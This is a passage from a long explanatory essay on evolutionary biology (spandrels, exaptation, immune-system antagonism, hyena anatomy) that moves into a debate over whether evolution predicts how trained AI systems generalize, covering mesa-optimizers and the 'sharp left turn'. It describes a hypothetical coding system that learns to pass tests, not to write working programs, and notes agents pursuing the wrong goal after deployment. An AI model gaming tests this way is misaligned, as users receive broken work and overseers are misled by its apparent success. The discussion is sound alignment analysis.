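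A rule about cues can also fail outside the range where it was measured. Suppose a biologist had watched flies only at natural ponds and found that they preferred the more polarized ones. "The more polarized, the better" and "the closer to 80 per cent, the better" would have fitted equally well, because no pond exceeds 80 per cent. The first rule held up to the darkest tray for most of the flies beside the Hudson, but it failed somewhere above 87 per cent for the biting midges and long-legged flies. Finding that failure required putting out a darker tray.

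## Traits that selection did not choose: the spandrels critique

Mayflies lay their eggs on asphalt because selection favoured flying towards polarized light when that light came from water. This explanation assumes that the response once had a benefit, but many traits never had a benefit of their own. Blood is red because of the chemistry of the molecule that carries oxygen. Even if blushing attracted mates, that wouldn't explain why blood is red. Its redness is a spandrel, meaning a by-product of other traits rather than something selection favoured for its own sake.

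The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin borrowed the word "spandrel" from architecture in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). The dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on four round arches. Where two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space, or spandrel, below the dome. Any dome set on four arches this way leaves four such spaces. Mosaicists put an evangelist in the upper part of each one and, in the narrow part below, a man pouring water from a pitcher, who represents one of the four biblical rivers. The pictures fit so well that a visitor might wrongly think the architect made the spaces to hold them.

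Gould and Lewontin accused evolutionary biologists of making the visitor's mistake. In what they called the adaptationist programme, a biologist divides an organism into traits and explains each as the best design for some task. If a trait is not the best design, the biologist supposes that improving it would have made something else worse, and that the organism as a whole is still the best possible compromise. Gould and Lewontin compared this reasoning to that of Dr Pangloss in Voltaire's *Candide*, who thought that noses exist to carry spectacles.

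Biologists can make a mistake as soon as they divide an organism into traits. Gould and Lewontin regarded the human chin as the result of different growth in two regions of the lower jaw, the one that holds the teeth and the one beneath it, rather than as a separate part. If they are right, the chin may have no purpose apart from whatever explains the growth of each region.

Gould and Lewontin also objected to treating a trait's present use as the reason it arose. A sign beside a model *Tyrannosaurus* in Boston suggested that the animal's tiny front legs may have helped it to stand up. They didn't doubt that the animal used its front legs for something. But its ancestors had longer ones, and a use for short legs doesn't explain why they shrank. Gould and Lewontin thought the legs probably shrank as a side effect of growth in the head and hind legs.

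Gould and Lewontin's third complaint was that biologists accepted any plausible story. David Barash had placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs of mountain bluebirds, once before the females laid eggs and twice afterwards. Before laying, the returning males attacked the dummy and, to a lesser extent, their mates. After laying, they attacked the dummy less each time and hardly attacked their mates. Barash concluded that males guard against infidelity while another male could still father the chicks. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might simply have recognized the dummy, and that Barash could have checked by showing it to other males for the first time after the eggs were laid. When other researchers tried a similar experiment on eastern bluebirds, the males never attacked their mates, and the researchers suggested that replacement females must be scarcer in that species.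 Pierce and Ollason later objected to researchers adjusting foraging models in the same way after a prediction failed.

### Alternatives to direct adaptation

Gould and Lewontin listed five alternatives to the idea that selection shaped a trait for its present use. One is genetic drift, the process by which luck in which individuals reproduce makes genes more or less common. Even a helpful mutation usually disappears this way. If it raises fitness by a small fraction s, its chance of spreading through the population is about 2s, so a mutation with a 1 per cent advantage disappears about 98 times in 100.

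Selection on one trait can also change another. In certain mites, flies and beetles that feed on short-lived fungi, females reproduce while still larvae, and the young eat their mother from the inside. Gould and Lewontin thought selection had favoured rapid breeding and that the mothers' larval form was mostly a by-product.

Selection and good design can occur without each other. A mutation that doubles the number of eggs a female lays will spread, even if food is so limited that no more young survive than before. Conversely, many corals and sponges suit the local currents because the water shapes them as they grow. Genetically identical parts of one colony can grow into different shapes in different places.

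Sometimes several designs work equally well. *Cerion* land snails on windy, rocky coasts in the Bahamas almost always have white, thick, squat shells. They have two ways of becoming white, two of becoming thick and three of becoming squat, and all twelve combinations exist. Snails on different islands probably have different combinations because of their history, not because one combination works better.

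The last alternative is the one that San Marco illustrates, in which a part that exists for other reasons acquires a use.

### Exaptation and developmental constraint

*Exaptation* (Gould and Vrba, 1982) calls such parts exaptations. An exaptation is useful now, but selection built it for some other role, or for no role at all. The paper reserves "adaptation" for a feature that selection built for its present role. One example, taken from Darwin, is the unfused skull of a young mammal, which helps the head pass through the birth canal. Young birds and reptiles also have unfused skulls, though they only have to get out of an egg, so help with birth can't be the original reason the bones are unfused.

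The black heron, an African bird, hunts by spreading its wings over shallow water to make shade in which it can see fish. Its wings appear no different from those of closely related herons that don't hunt this way. Gould and Vrba therefore called the wings an exaptation for shading, and they called the posture, which seems to have a genetic basis, an adaptation for fishing. The example also helps answer critics who asked, in a letter to The New York Review of Books, who or what was supposed to be "co-opting" by-products. In the heron's case, it was presumably natural selection acting on the posture.

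A developmental constraint is a limit on the variants available to selection, set by how an organism grows. For example, mammal embryos still form gill arches, although mammals have no gills. In *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?* (1983), the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr explained that the arches have become part of a developmental system, and that going through this stage is apparently less of a disadvantage than eliminating it.

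*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) illustrates this kind of limit with a word puzzle. Turning HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time takes four changes if any string of letters is allowed. Arthur requires every step to be a real word, just as every ancestor must be a viable organism. His route then takes five changes, through HEAL, TEAL, TELL and TALL. Some pairs of words may have no route between them. A modeller can add such a constraint to an optimizer model, but only after discovering it.

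By-products can also affect fitness even if selection never acted on them directly. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* describes a model in which selection acts directly on the number of mature egg-bearing follicles in the ovaries, and large brains follow as a by-product. In the model, larger brains typically help at first and become slightly harmful later. A biologist who measured only the early benefit could easily conclude that selection was acting directly on brain size.

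### How to test for selection

Mayr agreed that biologists had told many bad adaptive stories, but thought the remedy was to test them better. He argued that biologists can probably never prove that a trait arose by chance, but can show that selection would favour it, so they should accept chance only after their attempts to explain the trait by selection have failed. Trying a second hypothesis when the first fails is normal in every science, and asking what an organ is for has often led to discoveries. William Harvey discovered the circulation of the blood partly by asking why veins have valves.

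Comparing species is one way to test an adaptive claim. Mayr describes research showing that unrelated fleas often evolved similar bristles and spines on the same kind of host. These match the host's hair so closely that an expert can glance at a newly discovered flea and correctly describe some features of its host. This match would be hard to explain if the bristles were just by-products of each flea's own anatomy.

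Mayr also claimed that all of Gould and Lewontin's alternatives ultimately depend on natural selection. This claim is hard to reconcile with drift, but it is reasonable for the chin, since selection may have acted on both of the growing regions that produce the chin.

Von Cramon-Taubadel, Scott and colleagues (2026) have since tested the chin example directly in *Is the human chin a spandrel?* They took 46 measurements from the skulls and jaws of 532 humans and other apes from 15 species or subspecies. They then estimated the measurements of the apes' ancestors and calculated how much change drift alone would have produced on each branch of the family tree. On the branch from our last common ancestor with chimpanzees to modern humans, the skull and jaw had changed more than drift would explain.

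The next step was to separate the traits that selection had acted on from those that had changed along with them. Suppose tooth size and a chin measurement are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5. If selection reduces tooth size by one unit and does not act directly on the chin, the chin measurement will still fall by half a unit. Someone who knows the correlation can subtract this half unit from the observed change, and anything left over is evidence of direct selection on the chin.

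Von Cramon-Taubadel and colleagues applied a version of this calculation to all 46 measurements and found direct selection on only three of the nine traits related to the chin. The other six showed no selection or only indirect selection. They concluded that the chin is largely a by-product of selection for smaller front teeth and of changes to the skull associated with walking upright. The evidence is indirect, because the nine traits describe the front of the jaw in all apes and don't isolate the bony point that only humans have. Still, the study shows that researchers need not treat by-product explanations as a last resort. Nobody can prove that drift caused a change, but researchers can calculate how much change drift would cause and reject drift as the explanation if the observed change is too large.

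### Optimality as a research strategy

In *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology* (1983), Dennett defended adaptationist reasoning. He considered it a close relative of the intentional stance that bases its predictions on good design instead of rationality. He thought Gould and Lewontin had identified the pitfalls of doing this carelessly, but not a fundamental objection to doing it.

Parker and Maynard Smith (1990), in *Optimality theory in evolutionary biology*, likewise saw optimality models as a way to test biologists' understanding of adaptations and constraints, not to show that organisms are optimal. But such models make a substantial assumption. Orzack and Sober (1994) say in *Optimality models and the test of adaptationism* that modellers focus on visible traits because they expect selection to overcome any genetic or developmental constraint on a trait that matters enough. That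 expectation is more plausible for feeding, which obviously affects survival, than for a trait whose importance nobody has established.

Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, argued that the debate continues partly because people confuse different questions, such as whether selection shaped most traits and whether biologists should start by looking for adaptations. Mayr and Dennett make a good case for starting there. But a good strategy for discovering functions can be a poor basis for predicting behaviour in a new environment. A researcher who guesses the wrong function can correct the guess when a test fails, while someone who uses the same guess to make a prediction may find out that it was wrong only when the prediction fails.

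Critics also attacked the San Marco example itself. Steadman notes in *The Spandrels of San Marco or Rather the Pendentives* that the correct architectural term for the triangles is "pendentives". Dennett argued that the dome could have rested on brackets or squinches (small arches across the corners) instead of on the triangles. In *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype* (1997), Gould replied that the number of triangles and their rough shape are inevitable by-products, whatever structural role the triangles play. He extended "spandrel" to cover any "spaces left over", including the hollow in the middle of some snails' shells, which certain species use as a brood chamber.

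Both have a point, since putting a dome on four arches inevitably produces the triangles, but a dome can be built without them. To show that a biological trait is a by-product, one therefore has to specify what selection favoured and what limits it worked within, and then show that the trait follows from the two together.

### Deriving a by-product in the immune system

François, Hemery and colleagues did this in *Phenotypic spandrel* (2015) for a puzzling feature of the immune system called antagonism. T cells are immune cells that look for signs of infection by testing molecules on the surfaces of other cells. A T cell has to respond to a few foreign molecules among a vast number of the body's own. One leading theory is that it tells them apart by how long they stay bound to its receptors. In antagonism, molecules that bind slightly too briefly to trigger a response can stop the cell from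 responding to other molecules that would otherwise trigger one.

Each molecule has a quality q, such as its binding time, and we suppose the cell should respond when q is above some threshold q\*, regardless of how many molecules there are. The cell responds when some chemical output inside it reaches a level θ. The derivation has three steps.

1. If every molecule has exactly the threshold quality, the output must be θ however many there are. Otherwise the number of molecules would affect the decision.
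2. Slightly lowering the quality of one molecule, by an amount d, must lower the output by about A × d, where A is a positive number. Otherwise the cell would not respond more to better molecules.
3. Start with N₁ molecules at the threshold, so that the output is θ. Add N₂ more at the threshold, and by step 1 the output is still θ. Now lower the quality of the added molecules by d. By step 2, the output becomes

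θ − N₂ × A × d

This is below θ, so the cell no longer responds. The N₁ original molecules haven't changed, and they would have triggered a response on their own.

In the simplest network that François and colleagues describe, the cell makes receptors at a fixed rate and all the molecules share them, so the output equals the average quality of the molecules present. The table compares this cell with one that adds up the qualities. The averaging cell responds when its output reaches 4, and the adding cell responds at 400.

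| Molecules present | Averaging cell | Adding cell |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of quality 4.2 | 4.2, responds | 420, responds |
| The same 100, plus 50 of quality 3 | 3.8, no response | 570, responds |
| 140 of quality 3 | 3.0, no response | 420, responds |

The adding cell has no antagonism, but it responds to a large number of harmless molecules (last row). The averaging cell avoids that error but misses a real threat (second row).

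The proof assumes that the output changes smoothly as the molecules change, which François and colleagues think the cell's biochemistry ensures. A cell that could pick out the longest binding time and ignore all the others would discriminate perfectly without antagonism. Antagonism therefore results from the task and a limit on the cell's machinery, much as the triangles result from the dome and the arches. In earlier computer simulations, networks that evolved to discriminate by binding time always developed antagonism, although nothing in the simulation rewarded it.

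### Predicting a trait that has no function

A biologist can predict how an adaptation will misfire by asking which cue selection tuned it to and looking for that cue in the new environment. For example, a biologist can predict this way that mayflies will lay eggs on a shiny road. A by-product has no such cue of its own, so the biologist has to work out what it is a by-product of.

In experiments, antagonism is strongest for molecules just below the threshold and vanishes for those that bind very briefly, as the body's own molecules do. A biologist who didn't know the derivation might naturally guess that antagonism exists to stop the immune system from attacking the body, but in that case the body's own molecules should suppress the response most strongly.

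A model based on structure can also mislead if it has the wrong structure. The averaging network makes the same wrong prediction as the guess about function, because the more briefly a molecule binds, the more it lowers the average. More realistic models include kinetic proofreading, in which a receptor must complete several chemical steps while the molecule stays bound, and starts again if the molecule leaves. The signal is then roughly proportional to the binding time raised to the power of the number of steps. With five steps, a molecule that binds for half as long produces about one thirty-second of the signal. In these models, antagonism fades for molecules far below the threshold.

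The three-step derivation thus predicts that antagonism will exist near the threshold whatever the details, but predicting its strength elsewhere requires knowing the machinery. Function may still help explain that machinery. François and colleagues point out that an immune system could not detect infections if the body's own molecules suppressed it, so selection would have favored weakening the antagonism that it couldn't remove.

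A by-product can also be very useful for prediction without having a function. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* gives the example of the heart's "lub-dub" sound, which is intricate and predicts physical exertion well, so one might think it important to how the heart works. Someone who believed that hearts beat in order to make this sound could predict the sound of a healthy heart quite accurately. They could not predict the sound of a heart with a leaking valve, but someone who understood how blood flows through the valves might.

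The starlings' choices between two keys may be a behavioural example of a spandrel. If Kacelnik and colleagues are right, each key triggers a separate response, and the choice is a by-product of which response comes first. That would explain why response times predicted the choices and the amount of food on offer did not.

### Spotted hyenas

It can be hard to tell an adaptation from a by-product. Female spotted hyenas have a clitoris as large as a male's penis, and fused labia that look like a scrotum. When two hyenas meet, they stand head to tail and sniff each other's genitals for 10 to 15 seconds. Hans Kruuk, the leading expert on the species, inferred in 1972 that the females' organs evolved for this ceremony, which helps hyenas that have been wandering alone rejoin their clan.

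Gould and Vrba suggested that the male-like genitals of female spotted hyenas were a by-product. The females are larger than males and dominate them, perhaps because of high levels of androgens, the hormones that also produce male genitals. On this account, selection favoured size and dominance, the hormones also produced the genitals, and hyenas later came to use them in the greeting ceremony. A 1979 study found that female spotted hyenas had as much androgen in their blood as males. In the two other hyena species it compared, females had much less androgen than males, did not dominate them and had ordinary genitals.

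These measurements fit the by-product account but don't establish it. Gould and Vrba conceded that the story could be reversed, though the result would be somewhat forced. Selection might have raised androgen levels because the ceremony required prominent genitals, which would make size and dominance the by-products. A reply to Gould in Boston Review added that even if we know how the organ develops, we still need to explain why selection allowed it to spread. This matters here because females give birth through the organ.

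The order of events matters little for predicting what happens to an individual hyena. If a female is exposed to far less androgen before birth, both stories predict that her genitals will be less like a male's, because both give the hormone the same role. An experiment that showed otherwise would be evidence against both. Both also predict that a female raised in a zoo, who never meets another hyena, will still develop the organ, since its growth doesn't depend on whether the ceremony is useful to her.

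Even the future evolution of the species depends more on what the organs and dominance contribute to fitness now, and on how tightly the hormone links them, than on which came first. The choice between the stories matters most before the mechanism is known, because it affects where researchers look. Kruuk's account drew attention to the ceremony, and Gould and Vrba's drew it to the hormones.

Whether a response counts as a misfiring adaptation or a by-product also depends on how one divides behaviour into traits, the step that Gould and Lewontin warned about. Selection favoured the mayflies' attraction to polarized light, so their attraction to asphalt is a misfiring adaptation. But selection never favoured an attraction to roads, so one could equally call it a by-product of the way mayflies find water. Either way, knowing the response's function lets a biologist predict behaviour only within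 the range of light that natural water reflects. For all the flies tested beside the Hudson, the benefit of the response was finding water, so predicting which families would not favour the darkest tray would have required knowing how each family's eyes and nervous system respond to light that no pond reflects.

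## The argument from evolved organisms to trained AI

Someone who predicts what an AI system will do in deployment from the goal it seemed to pursue in training may be in the position of a biologist who has watched flies only at natural ponds. The argument for this comparison has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection and AI training both keep dispositions because of the results those dispositions had in a limited range of conditions.
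2. Within that range, several different dispositions can give equally good results.
3. Outside that range, the same dispositions can lead to different behaviour.
4. Therefore, a goal that accurately summarizes a system's behaviour in training may fail to predict its behaviour in deployment.

Suppose a company trains a system to write computer programs and rewards it whenever a program passes a set of automatic tests. If the tests are thorough, a system that tends to write programs that work will earn the same reward as one that tends to write programs that pass tests. Someone who saw only the training could describe either system as having the goal of writing working programs. But a customer whose tests are full of gaps may get working programs from the first system and broken ones from the second.

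This conclusion leaves open whether the prediction will fail, and whether anyone will come to harm if it does. Many people who compare AI with evolution draw a much stronger conclusion, that powerful AI systems will probably acquire goals that lead them to harm people. To reach it, they also have to show four things that don't follow from a mayfly laying its eggs on a road: that the systems will represent goals and plan to achieve them, that these goals will differ enough from the intended ones to matter, that pursuing them would hurt people, and that developers won't correct the problem in time.

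### How the argument developed

The idea behind the premises comes from evolutionary psychology, which studies the mind as a product of natural selection. Two of its founders, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, wrote in 1992 that organisms are better thought of as executing adaptations than as maximizing fitness. In the passage quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, they argued that selection cannot tailor an individual's behaviour to its particular situation. It can only spread dispositions that worked for earlier individuals.

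Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known advocates of the view that advanced AI will kill everyone, used taste buds to explain the idea in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007). Fifty thousand years ago, a liking for sugar and fat led people to scarce and valuable food. People still have the same taste buds, but in rich countries calories are plentiful and often harmful. The LessWrong Wiki points out that if taste buds maximized fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

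Evan Hubinger and colleagues applied the idea to machine learning in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They called a training process a base optimizer because it searches for a system that scores well on some objective. If the resulting system itself works by searching for actions that score well on an objective, they called it a mesa-optimizer and its objective a mesa-objective. Their example of a base optimizer was evolution. Roughly speaking, evolution selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, which counts both an organism's own offspring and the help it gives to relatives who share its genes. It has produced plants, which don't pursue goals, as well as humans, who do but seldom aim at genetic fitness.

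Hubinger and colleagues also defined a behavioural objective, the objective an observer would recover by perfect inference from what the system does. It is an as-if goal, whereas a mesa-objective is one the system actually uses. The modest conclusion applies whether or not a system has a mesa-objective, since a mayfly can lay its eggs on a road without planning anything. A system that plans raises a further worry, because it may find effective new ways to pursue the wrong goal in conditions where a simpler system would flounder.

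In 2022 Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used evolution to argue that AI would take a "sharp left turn". Soares expected an AI system's abilities to start working in many new areas at once, while whatever had kept its behaviour acceptable failed to carry over. Apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. Their human descendants learned to reason about almost anything, including genes, but they didn't start eating or having sex for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms to have sex without reproducing.

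Yudkowsky made a similar argument the same year in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) brought the argument to general readers. One of its examples is sucralose. Selection gave people a taste for sweet food because sweet food contained energy, and people then made sucralose, which is sweet but contains almost no energy.

### Humans, contraception and fitness

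Later in 2022, Soares separated two claims in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. One is that people don't maximize inclusive fitness, which Soares hoped was uncontroversial. The other is that the future would not be very good if AI systems valued goodness only in the way people value fitness.

Soares defended the claim about people with two thought experiments, each involving an offer that a fitness maximizer would accept. He asked whether you would let someone replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a reasoning module that served your fitness better. He also asked whether you would agree to die if something then used your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible.

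Ordinary behaviour supports the same claim. Some sperm donors have fathered hundreds of children with little effort. A man with two children could therefore raise his fitness about fiftyfold by fathering a hundred more this way, yet very few men try. A model in which men maximize their descendants would predict that many would try.

Contraception, the usual example, is less clear than it looks. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), Kaj Sotala objected that the desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving children. A child dies unless someone looks after it for years, so people also needed to want children and to want to protect them. Long before modern contraception, parents could limit their families by neglecting or killing infants. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have smaller families than farmers, who find them an asset.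 Sotala concluded that people still weigh the same desires, but modern conditions have changed the result.

Infanticide isn't a close substitute for contraception, though. A mother who kills a newborn has already been through a dangerous and exhausting pregnancy, which a condom costing almost nothing could have prevented. Sotala may be right that the desires haven't changed, but they produce six children on a farm and one in a city. Someone who had watched only farmers might have concluded that people have as many children as they can afford, and so predicted that wealthy city dwellers would have enormous families.

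Jacob Cannell denied that humans have failed at fitness in any important sense. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) measures a species' success by how many copies of its genes it has made, and puts humans more than 10,000 times above a typical great ape species. Cannell argued that if intelligence tended to break the link between behaviour and reproduction, we should find the ruins of intelligent species that stopped reproducing, and that we find none.

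The absence of ruins is weak evidence. Cannell acknowledged that we wouldn't be here to discuss this if our ancestors had died out that way. And if very few species ever come close to developing technology, we wouldn't expect to find ruins even if most of those that came close soon went extinct.

Critics replied in the comments that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, which is different from making more copies in total. Suppose a gene makes its carriers use up resources that every animal needs. The animals reproduce alone, and those without the gene leave 1.2 offspring each when it is rare but only 0.9 when nearly all the others carry it. If carriers always leave 10 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, the gene spreads at every stage. Once every animal has it, each leaves 0.99 offspring and the population shrinks. Sotala gives a similar textbook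 example, in which some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. Once the whole population is trees, they shade one another and produce less fruit than the bushes did.

Most of this disagreement arises because Cannell asked how the species has fared, while Soares asked what individual people pursue. If couples have six children and two survive to adulthood, the population is steady, but if they have three and all survive, it grows by half each generation. An observer who attributed that growth to a stronger desire for children would be wrong, because couples are having half as many.

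Cannell also expected selection to correct any serious failure. Some people consciously want many descendants, and if other motives stopped producing enough children, the genes behind that desire would become more common. This is plausible, but it would take generations, during which a model of people as fitness maximizers would keep making bad predictions. Because Cannell counts only something close to extinction as failure, the size of the human population is at most evidence against the stronger conclusion about AI, and does not count against the modest one.

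### Whether selection has a target

Sotala mainly objects to the claim that evolution optimized humans for fitness. A breeder selecting moths for a light colour might start with 100, of which 36 carry two copies of a light variant of a gene, 48 carry one light and one dark, and 16 carry two dark. The breeder keeps all of the first group, three-quarters of the second (36) and half of the third (8), because some moths with dark variants still look light enough.

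If each of these 80 moths passes on 100 gene copies, the light variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45. The dark variant goes from 80 copies to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. These numbers measure how strongly the breeder favoured the light variant, but it would be odd to say that the breeder was choosing fit moths rather than light ones. Sotala thinks the same is true when birds select moths by eating the ones they can see. Birds spared light moths before the Industrial Revolution and dark ones in sooty cities, so selection had no single target throughout.

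Soares agreed that evolution can't want anything. The modest argument requires only that dispositions spread because of their results in certain conditions, which is what Sotala describes. The moths also illustrate the other premises. Eight of the 80 that the breeder kept have no light variant. If they look pale because of what they ate as caterpillars, their offspring may turn out dark on a different diet. "Bred to be light" describes all 80 correctly in the breeder's shed, but it would be a poor guide to the color of some of their descendants elsewhere.

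Sotala drew a more hopeful lesson for AI. People mostly still pursue the things that selection favoured, such as the survival of their children. Unlike nature, developers can also keep the selection criterion constant, so a trained system should be more likely to do what they selected it to do.

It is hard to say what an organism or an AI was selected for. "Flies to water" and "flies to polarized light" described the same mayflies until there were roads, which also reflect polarized light. Keeping the selection criterion constant doesn't solve this problem. A company that always rewards programs for passing its tests still doesn't know what its system will do when the tests are bad.

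Zack Davis's *The Standard Analogy* presents the dispute as a dialogue between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir. Simplicia points out that we say farmers breed cows for milk, not for fitness. By the same standard, she argues, evolution optimized humans to mate, hunt, gather, find allies and avoid disease, and humans do roughly that. Doomimir replies that humans in their ancestral environment would have looked as if they were optimizing fitness. Simplicia thinks aliens watching those humans could still have predicted that their civilized descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun instead of gene frequencies.

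She may well be right about the aliens, but they would have had to learn what motivated people, because they couldn't have predicted a taste for ice cream from fitness alone. Her reply therefore supports the modest conclusion. It counts against the stronger one, because observers who can foresee where a system will go wrong have a chance to prevent it.

### Whether a lifetime is the closer comparison

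Evolution and AI training also work differently. The usual training method, gradient descent, calculates how small changes to the numbers inside a system would affect its errors, then adjusts those numbers to reduce the errors. Erden and Faltings describe this as a kind of selection in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025). Training starts with a large pool of random patterns in the system's connections, strengthens those that reduce error and weakens the rest. Unlike evolution, it doesn't keep adding new variation to what it has already built. But both processes keep what gave good results, which is all the first premise requires.

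Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, raised a more serious difference between evolution and AI training. Selection changes genomes, and each genome sets up a brain that then learns for a lifetime. Assuming a conservative two learning steps per second, a brain takes about 1.2 billion steps in the 20 years between generations. AI training is more like this learning than like the selection of genomes, because it adjusts the system's own connections.

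People alive today therefore trained in the modern world, on ice cream among other things, rather than on the savannah. Pope describes ancestral and modern humans as different training runs. Comparing them can show that different experiences produce different people, but it provides little evidence about how a system will behave in a new environment once its training is over.

This greatly weakens the human examples, but they still have some force. Selection also shaped the link between tasting something sweet and wanting more of it, and that link stayed the same while the food supply changed.

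Pope's objection is much weaker for animals that can't learn from their mistakes. A mayfly gets no chance to revise its response to polarized light. Many deployed AI systems resemble the mayfly in this respect, because their developers stop training them before release.

Learning within a lifetime can also fail. The gannets learned to follow fishing boats because it filled their own stomachs, and the health of their chicks played no part in that learning. If Pope is right that lifetime learning is the better comparison, the gannets are better evidence about AI than the mayflies.

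People's indifference to fitness is limited evidence about AI for a related reason. A genome influences a brain only indirectly, and our ancestors had no concept of a gene, so they could hardly have acquired a desire to spread genes as such. AI developers can adjust a system's connections directly and give it many descriptions of what people want. Defenders of the analogy can reply that people don't need to know genetics to want grandchildren, and that those who do understand genetics still don't live for their genes. This shows that learning about a goal late in life doesn't make people adopt it, but it is weaker evidence about a system that encounters the goal throughout its training.

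Pope was arguing against the prediction of a sharp left turn. Other animals lose nearly everything they have learned when they die, but humans pass some of it on through culture. Pope calculated that even if only a ten-thousandth survives, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. AI developers don't throw away learning on this scale, so they can't get a similar leap by starting to keep it. Pope did think AI could progress very quickly in other ways, for example if AI systems contributed to AI research, as they now increasingly do.

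To argue that evolution has no lessons for AI, Pope imagined a company whose cars explode because its owners use landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn nothing from this, since they would never use landmines. The standard this implies seems good: a comparison should carry over only if the mechanism behind it does. The mechanism behind humanity's sudden leap probably doesn't carry over to AI, but the one behind the mayflies' mistake does, because it doesn't require genomes or two levels of learning. A process kept a response that worked while two properties occurred together, and the response failed when they no longer did.

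Pope would object even to this use of evolution. In a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Pope objected to treating the human leap as evidence of a coming leap in AI, and also to attempts to save evolution as an informative analogy for other aspects of AI. The modest conclusion does not depend on the analogy, because one can state its premises about training without mentioning evolution. The animals are then well-studied examples of a general problem and provide no special evidence about AI.

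### Choosing the training environment

Simplicia's best argument is that developers have far more control than nature had. She says selection responds only to which genes become more common, while developers can supply billions of examples of the output they want and choose the training conditions in detail. Even Doomimir accepts that what a system learns in training sometimes works far outside the range it was trained on. He guesses that the shortest program that does one kind of arithmetic correctly for all numbers up to a googol (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros) would also work for larger numbers.

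Widening the training range eliminates rival dispositions. In the square-root patches used earlier, three rules for leaving worked equally well when every trip took nine seconds. If a trainer adds 25-second trips, only the rule "stay as long as the last trip took" gives the best stay for both trip lengths.

Suppose the animal meets patches where the food runs out faster, so that t seconds of feeding yield a fraction t/(t + 1) of a patch's food. The animal should leave when its current rate, 1/(t + 1)², falls to the average over the whole cycle, t/((t + 1)(T + t)), where T is the travel time. This simplifies to t² = T, so after a 25-second trip the best stay is five seconds. An animal that stays as long as it travelled feeds for 25 seconds and gets 31 per cent less food per second than if it left after five.

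The trainer could have tried trips of every possible length in the original patches without discovering this, because the trainer needed to vary the patches. Developers can likewise make the third premise matter less by exposing their system to more conditions beforehand, but only if they think of the right things to vary. The trainer couldn't have worked out what to vary from the goal "maximize the rate of gain", because it described every rule equally well. Formal results on how many goals fit one pattern of behaviour make the same difficulty precise.

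Developers can also choose a criterion that rewards something they didn't have in mind. Breeders who selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop got more aggressive hens, whose neighbours laid fewer eggs. When experimenters selected insects for small subpopulations, the insects began to eat larvae, although one might have expected them to breed less. Doomimir takes these cases as proof that selection has surprising results. Simplicia says the results surprise people who haven't thought carefully about what they are selecting for. A breeder who compared whole coops, for example, would have removed the advantage a hen gets from bullying her neighbours.

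Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the dispute in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse: An opinionated review* (2025). Byrnes thought that the real history of human evolution was not a great analogy for AI, and proposed a fictional version in which someone deliberately designs the process. Unlike evolution, a designer can foresee problems and intervene. But Byrnes didn't think this settled the dispute in the optimists' favour. He found their case stronger for systems that draw mainly on what humans already know, and the pessimists' case stronger for future systems that keep learning and inventing things for themselves.

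Invention creates conditions that training did not cover. Mayflies encounter roads only because people build them, whereas people invented condoms and sucralose themselves. A developer who wants to widen the training range for an inventive system therefore has to anticipate what the system will invent.

### Evidence from AI itself

When Doomimir offers human evolution as his empirical evidence, Simplicia complains that she was hoping for evidence about AI. Pope likewise thought that forecasts should rest mostly on what we learn from developing AI. In 2007 nobody could train a system with anything like today's abilities and see what it did, so a distant comparison with evolution may have been the best evidence available. Researchers can now train a system, change its environment and watch what it does, so they have little use for that comparison.

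Such experiments make the analogy unnecessary for the modest conclusion. In several of them, trained agents competently pursued the wrong thing when their environments changed, which is better evidence than the behavior of mayflies. If a particular kind of system doesn't fail this way, mayfly behavior is no reason to insist that it will. Animal studies can still suggest what to test. For instance, the trays beside the Hudson suggest testing a familiar cue at strengths that never occurred in training, as well as entirely new cues.

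Experiments can't settle the stronger conclusion as directly, because it concerns systems more capable than any researchers have tested. Doomimir says that current systems seem to work well because developers optimized them to seem good. Simplicia replies that their abilities come mostly from imitating human text, with a little reinforcement learning (training by reward) to steer them. Her reply is dated, because developers now use reinforcement learning much more heavily to train systems for long tasks. But a system that did what its developers intended would also seem good, so Doomimir's suspicion isn't evidence of harmful goals.

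Soares bases the stronger conclusion largely on what happens at extremes. Two goals that lead to similar actions in ordinary conditions can lead to very different ones in a system powerful enough to pursue either to the limit. People love their children and usually pass on their genes by raising them, but Soares expects parents would still love children who had given up their genomes.

Soares also described a common reply, which is that an AI system will have to deal with people and other intelligent systems, whose treatment of it will depend on whether they can trust it. According to this reply, similar pressures made humans nice, fair and honest, so they might do the same for AI. Soares called this wishful thinking that misunderstands where human niceness comes from, but left the argument for another time. We can't settle the disagreement by looking at human evolution, because it is a single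 case and both sides have an explanation for it.

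## Why one pattern of behaviour fits many goals

An observer who wants to know what a system is trying to achieve can often see only its behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning is a mathematical way to look for a reward that would explain that behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, starting with a reward and looking for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced some of the first inverse methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), thought these could help machines learn skills from experts and also reveal what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimizing.

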